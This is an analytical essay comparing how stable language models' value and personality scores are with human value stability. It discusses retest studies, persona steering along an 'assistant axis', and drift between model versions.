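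These effect sizes are not directly comparable with the changes over eight years, though they look as large as the biggest of them. Döring and Hillbrink used a different divisor, the standard deviation of the pupils' individual changes. Divided by the ordinary differences between pupils, the effects are about 0.22 and −0.39. In scale points, the two groups moved apart by 0.15 for universalism and 0.28 for conformity, and more than half of the conformity gap came from a rise in the control group's score. By comparison, the scores of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 shifted by an estimated 0.6 to 0.8 points on average when only the text format changed.

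The film had no visible effect on the pupils' rank order. The same calculation gives .68 for the control group and .74 for the pupils who watched the film, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The control group's average score for power rose by 0.23 points and its score for conformity by 0.17 in a week, although nobody had tried to influence the pupils. Both changes were statistically significant. They amount to roughly a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation, as much as power rose among the young adults in eight years. The second round took place on the last day before the school holidays, which may have contributed. Individual pupils' scores changed more than the average did, typically by about half a point per value. Most of that change must be noise, whereas the estimate for GPT-3.5 contains very little noise because it describes averages over 50 answer orders.

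Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, used a half-hour exercise to strengthen benevolence in 142 students in the United States and Israel. In part of it, students persuaded themselves that helping others is important, while a control group did a similar exercise about how flexible personality is. Benevolence rose and stayed higher for at least four weeks, and students became more willing to volunteer. Döring and Hillbrink quote effects of 0.53 and 0.37 from these experiments.

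Weaker cues seem to have much less effect. *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* reports two experiments, one with a large online sample and one with a sample of the general population. The experiments used established methods of priming (bringing a value to mind without arguing for it) and found no strong or consistent effect on values or behaviour. An unrelated chat or a game of chess is a weaker cue than a prime, so it would probably hardly change people's answers. This is the best available support for what Kovač and colleagues expect, though it is indirect.

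People report different values when asked about a different situation. In *Basic human values during the COVID-19 outbreak*, participants rated portraits from a 21-item version of the PVQ from 0 to 100, for their usual life and for the pandemic. Conservation values averaged 50.6 for usual life and 61.0 for the pandemic, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations, while self-transcendence barely changed (81.1 and 82.3). On a six-point scale, the rise in conservation would be about half a point. Fewer people completed the ratings for the pandemic, so a small part of the difference may reflect who answered. Asking people about both situations also encourages them to report a contrast, much like telling a model to immerse itself in a divorce.

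### Matching each kind of change

The table pairs each change researchers have made to a model's context with the closest human situation. A dash marks a comparison that none of these studies made.

| Change for the model | Nearest human counterpart | Result in people | Result in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test again | Same questionnaire a week later | Rank-order *r* of .68 (pupils) | Reliability of .67 to .96 on a trait test; – for personas' rank order |
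| Reworded questions | Another questionnaire on the same values | – | More scatter in large models, no significant difference in small ones |
| Unrelated topic | Same questionnaire after an unrelated chat | – | Rank-order *r* of up to .50 in 2024 and .81 on the leaderboard |
| Prompt for or against a value | Film or exercise meant to change values | 0.15 and 0.28 points (film) | 1.3 to 3.6 points between opposite prompts |
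| Description of a life event | Ratings for usual life and for a pandemic | About 0.5 points (conservation) | About 1 point (neuroticism, GPT-4o-mini after divorce) |
| Different role | Same person with family, friends or boss | Detectable differences, – for a coefficient | 1.8 points (tradition, non-religious and Orthodox personas) |
| – | Eight years of life | Rank-order *r* of .66 | – |

In the rows with figures for both, the models moved two to more than ten times as far as the people. The comparisons are loose, because a prompt can instruct a model to favour power, while people watching a film about hitchhiking have to be persuaded. The roles are even less comparable, because a model told to play an Orthodox believer is supposed to become a different person, while someone talking to their boss is still the same person.

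Kovač and colleagues' 2023 study describes a model as a "superposition of perspectives" rather than an individual, with every prompt, even a neutral one, selecting a point of view. On this view, the human counterpart to moving from a chat to a C++ program would be moving from one person to another. GPT-3.5's order of values in those two formats correlated at .05, whereas the Italian-led study estimates that the profiles of two randomly chosen adolescents correlate at roughly .38. GPT-3.5 in C++ was thus less like GPT-3.5 in chat than one teenager is like another, although its flat scores in C++ may account for much of that. But the correlation between some of the music paragraphs was above .9, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every prompt produces a different person.

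The empty cell in the row for unrelated topics matters most, because the whole comparison rests on that change of topic. Researchers could fill it by giving a few hundred people the PVQ-40 twice, a week apart. One group would play chess before the first test and write a poem before the second, while a control group would play chess before both. The difference between the groups' correlations would show how a change of topic affects people's answers. The same design would work for a model's characters.

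## Whether fixed weights give fixed values

There is a simple argument that a language model must have steadier values than any person, whatever the questionnaires show:

1. A model's weights do not change while people use it.
2. The weights determine how the model responds to a text.
3. Having certain values is a matter of responding in certain ways.
4. So a model's values stay the same for as long as its weights do, whereas a person's brain changes throughout life, and the person's values can change with it.

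The argument's weak point is that "responding" can mean either the rule that links every possible context to an answer or the answers themselves. Fixed weights fix only the rule, and the answers still vary with the context.

### What the weights fix

A toy model with four weights shows the difference between fixed weights and fixed values. For each portrait in a questionnaire, it computes *z* = *a* + *bx*, where *a* and *b* are weights and *x* is the context (0 for an ordinary chat, 1 for a computer program). It answers "like me" with probability 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) and "not like me" otherwise.

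| Portrait | *a* | *b* | Probability of "like me" in a chat | Probability of "like me" in a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2 | −1.5 | .88 | .62 |
| Power | −2 | 3 | .12 | .73 |

In a chat, the toy model nearly always accepts the benevolence portrait and rejects the power portrait. Inside a program, it accepts power more often than benevolence, even though its four weights are the same. The order of the two values would be the same in both contexts if *b* were zero, or equal for both portraits, and training determines whether either condition holds. GPT-3.5's weights may have resembled the toy's in this respect, since its order of values in a chat barely predicted its order in C++.

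The same distinction applies to people. If a doctor could reset someone's brain to the same state every morning, that person might still answer a questionnaire differently after a funeral than after a party. The argument that fixed weights give fixed values is also too broad, since it implies that even a model that always picks the letter A has steady values.

The argument does establish something smaller. Let *D* be the variance of the lasting differences between individuals, *C* the variance that comes from contexts and *T* the variance that comes from change over time. Without measurement error, the rank-order correlation between two occasions is

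*r* = *D* / (*D* + *C* + *T*)

For a single version of a model, *T* is zero. The young adults' corrected correlation of .82 over eight years implies that *C* and *T* together were about 0.22 times *D*. A model's characters are therefore steadier than those young adults only if contexts disturb them by less than 0.22 times *D*, which has to be tested by experiment.

### The same prompt, many times

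The mildest test is to send a model exactly the same text again. The answer may still change, because the weights fix only the probability of each token, and chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to those probabilities. In a chat, the toy model accepts the power portrait with probability .12, so two chats would give different answers 2 × .12 × .88, or 21 per cent, of the time.

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, studied JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV takes a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each, but does not write text. The researchers used the Values Survey Module, a 24-question survey of cultural values by Geert Hofstede and Michael Minkov. They asked the questions in English and Arabic, for 24 personas and for no persona, and sent each of the 1,200 prompts 30 times in each of eight formats. For each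 call, they calculated the average answer implied by the probabilities. The intraclass correlation over the 30 calls was .997 in the main format, and the answers typically varied by only 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

That figure is not directly comparable with the intraclass correlations of .45 to .58 for people's values, which compare people's answers to the same questions years apart. JEV's coefficient compares prompts that differ in question, persona and language, and answers to different questions differ a lot, which raises the coefficient. A scatter of 0.03 gives .997 if the prompts' average answers have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. If the prompts differed only in persona, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same scatter would give .98. That is still very high, but it would measure repeatability over a few seconds, not stability over years.

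JEV was less consistent when the researchers looked only at its most probable answer, which was the same in all 30 calls for 83 to 89 per cent of prompts, depending on the format. For the remaining prompts, two options were probably so close in probability that a tiny fluctuation reversed their order.

*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found much more randomness in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model ten times on the PVQ-40 and on 1,613 everyday scenarios that required a choice between two values. They also had each model comment on each PVQ-40 portrait in about five sentences, again ten times, and used another model to classify the stance in each comment. The table shows the share of questions on which each model changed its response at least once in ten attempts.

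| Model | PVQ-40 ratings | Choices between two values | Stance in free text about the portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.6% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 34.1% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 77% |
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 42.5% |

Most of the contrast with JEV comes from how stability was measured. Asseri and Asseri averaged probabilities, so small variations have little effect on their results. Du and colleagues counted a question as unstable if even one of ten written answers differed, including when the model only moved from "like me" to "somewhat like me". A model that gives its most common answer 93 per cent of the time will give a different one at least once in ten attempts on 1 − .93¹⁰, or 52 per cent, of questions, which is Qwen's figure. Llama's figure of 77.5 per cent corresponds to a model that gives its most common answer about 86 per cent of the time.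 These calculations treat all the questions as equally uncertain, but they show that high flip rates can coexist with fairly steady preferences.

GLM4's results are harder to explain. It changed its rating on every portrait but never changed its choice in a scenario. Du and colleagues suspected that the number of options mattered, so they added four more to each scenario, including a neutral one. GLM4's flip rate then rose from 0 to 56.7 per cent, but Qwen's fell from 34.1 to 30.5 per cent, so the number of options isn't the whole explanation.

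Mistral is the clearest example of why repeated answers should not be taken as evidence of conviction. It never changed a rating when the prompt stayed the same, yet its comments on the same portraits took a consistent stance for only one portrait in ten. After minor changes to the prompt, including paraphrases, misspellings and rearranged options, it kept its original rating in only 20.5 per cent of cases, compared with the 16.7 per cent expected from random choice among six options. A habit of choosing one position in the list would explain both its perfect repetition and its different answers when the options moved. Three students who rated both the original and the paraphrased portraits gave the same answer 95 per cent of the time.

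### The same questions weeks later

If a model's weights stay the same, its answers should not change over time beyond the usual randomness. To test this, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 a set of personality questionnaires twice in December 2022, five days apart. They also gave the set twice to six other models in June 2024. They report that no model received an update between its two tests.

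Agreement between the two tests ranged from none to perfect. Of the 21 scales, 17 reached at least fair agreement for Llama 3, 16 for GPT-4o and 14 for GPT-3.5, but only six for GPT-4 and five for Gemini. GPT-4's two sets of answers agreed less than chance would predict on seven scales. The researchers had told the models to pretend to be human without specifying whom, so a model may have played a different person each time. GPT-3 and Mixtral gave the same answer to every question about public self-consciousness on both occasions, but the agreement coefficient was undefined because the answers did not vary.

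Newer models answer more consistently when asked the same question again. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that when Claude models were asked identical moral questions two to four weeks apart, between 97.5 and 98.8 per cent of their answers matched. A GPT model retested after only a few days gave matching answers 85.6 per cent of the time. The difference between the two companies' models is larger than any effect the longer interval seems to have had.

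The working paper *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) compares how letting time pass and retelling a dilemma affect models' choices. It covers eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V3.2. The temperature was set to zero, so that a model always chooses the most probable token. In each task, a model had to choose between two of Schwartz's ten values in a professional field such as medicine or defence. The tasks also varied in the severity of the consequences and the time available. The prompt named the values and the circumstances, and the model wrote a dilemma to fit them before choosing. Each model did this five times for each set of circumstances, writing a new story each time.

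When the tasks were repeated after three to four weeks, the models made the same choice in 91.7 to 98.6 per cent of them. They made the same choice across all five stories in only 57.4 to 69.2 per cent of cases. Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from how the dilemma is told and much less from chance.

That conclusion is probably right, but the two percentages exaggerate the gap, since one requires two answers to match and the other requires five. They can be put on the same scale. When five choices between two options aren't unanimous, they split four to one or three to two. In a four-to-one split 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, and in a three-to-two split 4 of the 10 do. The share of matching pairs is therefore

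unanimous share + (1 − unanimous share) × (between .4 and .6)

This gives 74 to 83 per cent for the least consistent model and 82 to 88 per cent for the most consistent. Changing the story therefore lowers agreement between two answers from above 90 per cent to roughly 80. Lee also reports that at least three of the five stories agreed in every case and treats this as evidence of a genuine preference, but any five choices between two options include at least three that agree.

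The study has other weaknesses. It retested only four of the seven fields. Data collection ran from 16 March to 10 April 2026, and Lee first used two of the models on 9 and 10 April, so those two can't have had a three-week gap between tests. Because the models wrote their own dilemmas, a new story may have changed the substance of a choice as well as its wording. Lee has not released the scenario texts, so others can't check whether this happened.

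The models' choices between security and universalism changed most easily. Lee attributes this to the two values being adjacent in Schwartz's theory, but benevolence, tradition and conformity lie between them on its circle of values. A better explanation is that nearly all the models ranked both values at or near the top. When two priorities are almost equally strong, small details of a story determine the choice. Choices between universalism and hedonism, which were far apart in the models' rankings, hardly ever changed. People's priorities of similar strength probably trade places more easily for the same reason.

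The setting also changed the models' order of priorities. Overall, four models put universalism first and four put security first. In defence scenarios, six of the eight put security first.

Models can also change their choices under direct opposition, even though their weights stay the same. Du and colleagues had a second copy of each model argue against its choice for up to nine rounds. Llama-3-8B changed its choice after a single argument in 91.9 per cent of the scenarios, while Mistral kept its choices longest.

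### One character or many

Researchers disagree about whether a model has a single set of values for its weights to fix. Kovač and colleagues (2023) describe a model as a superposition of perspectives, borrowing the term from quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in several states at once until measured. Even the language of a question affects which perspective the model expresses. They trace this to the training texts, which come from people with very different values, and doubt that further training on human ratings removes the variety, because the ratings also come from many different people. Shanahan and colleagues have proposed a related view, that a model plays a character suggested by the context. Kovač and colleagues prefer the broader term "perspective", since a log file or a program written by thousands of people has a perspective without being a character. On either view,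 step 3 of the argument does not apply, because a model has no values apart from those of the perspective or character it is currently expressing.

The opposing position is that companies train their models to play one character, the helpful assistant, and that this character's values are the ones that matter. *The Assistant Axis*, which tracked three open models through different kinds of conversation, also looked for such a character inside them. The researchers had each model answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each token. They averaged the activations for each role, which gave one point per role in a space of many dimensions. They then looked for the direction in which the roles differed most.

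That direction was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was within 3 per cent of the full range from the evaluator end. For Gemma 2, the researchers could repeat the analysis on the base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, and they found nearly identical directions.

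Each position is therefore partly right. The weights contain many characters, and a base model already arranges them in much the same way. Training then gives the model a usual place among them, close to the human professionals. According to the paper, training ties the model to this place only loosely. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations away from that place and told the model to act as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without the push, it introduced itself as a language model from Alibaba.

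Conversations also move a model along this direction. According to the paper, the user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply would lie, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position thus depends mostly on what the user has just written, and much less on where the model was before. A model that drifts away during a conversation about grief would probably return if the user asked for a packing list. People seem to be different, since the effects of what happens to them accumulate over the years.

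The researchers also found a way to tie the model down. If *h* is the set of activations at one point in the calculation, *v* the direction towards the assistant and *τ* a minimum, they replaced *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far *h* extends in the direction *v*. If the model is at or above the minimum, the formula leaves it alone. If it has fallen below, the formula moves it back up to the minimum. With this constraint, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60 per cent fewer harmful answers to role-play prompts designed to get around their training, and did no worse on four tests of ability. Fixed weights alone had not held the character in place, but an added constraint held it more firmly. The researchers measured harmful answers and not value profiles, so whether the same constraint would steady a model's answers to the PVQ-40 is an open question.

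*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) provides evidence for a stable core of values. Models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions in 54 runs, nine for each model. Some values, including honesty, were present from the first version and appeared in most runs of every model, whether it had made few or many revisions. Safety was not one of them, because Claude Sonnet listed it as a value in none of its nine runs, although the Claude models did treat it as a limit on their behaviour. A model revising its own text can easily keep a word that is already there, so persistence across revisions is weaker evidence than agreement between separate runs. Every major company also trains its models to express honesty, and we can learn little about any one model from a core that they all share.

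*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that people's scores stayed stable between an original personality questionnaire and a reworded one, while models' scores were volatile. It proposes describing a model's personality as a distribution of answers over contexts. If personality is described this way, part of the argument from fixed weights still holds. If the weights are fixed and people keep using the model for the same mix of purposes, its average priorities across those uses will stay constant, even if they vary from chat to chat. If the mix changes, for instance because more people start talking to it about their emotional problems, the average can shift without any change in the weights.

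### When a model changes under the same name

For a model that somebody has downloaded, step 1 of the argument is simply true. Users of a commercial chatbot can't be sure of it, because they choose a name, and the company decides what runs behind the name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same political questions to several chatbots twice a day for a month. On most days the answers varied only by the usual noise, but some shifts lasted for days:

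- Claude Sonnet 5 on several days gave August 2026 as the date when its knowledge ended, instead of January 2026, and its judgements changed on exactly those days.
- Mistral's chat interface changed in the middle of the month, and its judgements differed for the rest of the month.
- Claude Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

None of this proves that the weights changed, because companies usually add their own system prompts, and a change to those would have the same effect. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also found that behaviour drifted under an unchanged model name and could not identify the cause. It advises anyone who collects answers on different dates to repeat some of the earlier questions first, to see how much has changed.

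Larger reversals are possible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same programming interface, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The company can update the model behind that name without telling the user. The paper also cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same version gave different answers to repeated questions only 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time, so ordinary randomness is unlikely to explain changes of that size.

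### Values from one version to the next

When a company announces a new version of a model, the weights have changed, and the values may have changed too. The closest thing to a longitudinal study of Schwartz's values in one product is *Value Portrait* (2025), which scored three versions of GPT-4o. The paper describes the differences as minimal, though scores for universalism, benevolence, self-direction and achievement declined gradually. Universalism ranged from 0.26 to 0.47 and benevolence from 0.53 to 0.79, so benevolence was higher in every version. The version of GPT-4o tuned for ChatGPT scored lower on both (0.06 and 0.40). The order of these two values stayed the same while their levels changed, much as it does in adults.

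The Mistral Small models behaved differently. The September 2024 version scored −0.22 on benevolence and −0.38 on self-direction, far from the usual pattern. The paper reports a dramatic shift between that version and another but does not explain it. A company can change the training data or method between versions, so the new model may not resemble the old one.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* follows families of models over several years and reports that value profiles converged into an increasingly compact and coherent pattern from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Instruction tuning also shifted the profiles of Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, but in different directions, so tuning does more than make answers less random. A gradual trend may hide reversals between neighbouring versions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how evenly models treat matching prompts from opposite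 political sides. OpenAI's models rose from 40.8 per cent (GPT-4) to 64.7 (GPT-5), fell to 43.0 (GPT-5.2) and recovered to 57.2 (GPT-5.5). Claude's Opus models rose more gradually, from 36.5 per cent for Claude 3 Opus to 51.8 for Opus 4.7. These scores measure fairness, not value priorities, but they show that a successor can lose much of what its predecessor gained.

Small studies can easily miss such changes. According to the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), one study tested GPT-3.5 on the Big Five twice, two weeks apart, with a version change in between, and found no statistically significant difference in average scores. This could mean that nothing changed or that the test was too small to detect the change.

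### What would count as one model's lifetime

The comparison with a person's lifetime depends on what we count as a model's life. It could be a single conversation, since that is the only period in which earlier events affect a model's later answers the way experience affects a person's, unless the product saves notes and adds them to later contexts. That life would last minutes or hours, and the differences between the characters a model plays can disappear within that time, as they did with Mixtral.

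Stability could also be measured over the time that one set of weights is in use, typically months or a few years. The rule that links contexts to answers is constant during that time by definition, so finding it constant would not be informative. The fair human comparison, as for a change of topic, is one person's answers in different situations.

Someone who talks to "Claude" or "ChatGPT" for ten years will probably think of the product as the thing that lasts. Its weights change with every version, often several times a year, so the argument from fixed weights doesn't apply to it. Unlike changes in a person, these changes arrive all at once, and the company makes them partly on purpose. A new version trained from scratch is more like a member of the next generation than an older version of the same person, since it learned from many of the same texts as its predecessor but doesn't remember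 its predecessor's conversations.

To find out whether a product keeps its own values through these changes, researchers would have to compare how successive versions rank values and know how similar the rankings of unrelated models are. Lee's working paper allows a rough estimate of that second similarity, because it gives the win rates of all ten values for each of the eight models in defence scenarios. The average Spearman correlation across the 28 pairs of models, calculated from those figures, is .82. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, from two different companies, rank the values in exactly the same order. The least similar pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, correlate at .48, above the roughly .38 for two random adolescents. Defence scenarios push most models towards security, so the similarity may be lower in other fields.

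With a baseline of .82, even close agreement between versions is weak evidence of continuity. If the value orders of two successive versions correlated at .90, distinctive stability would be (.90 − .82) / (1 − .82), or .44. If they correlated at .82, the new version would be no more like its predecessor than like a competitor's model.
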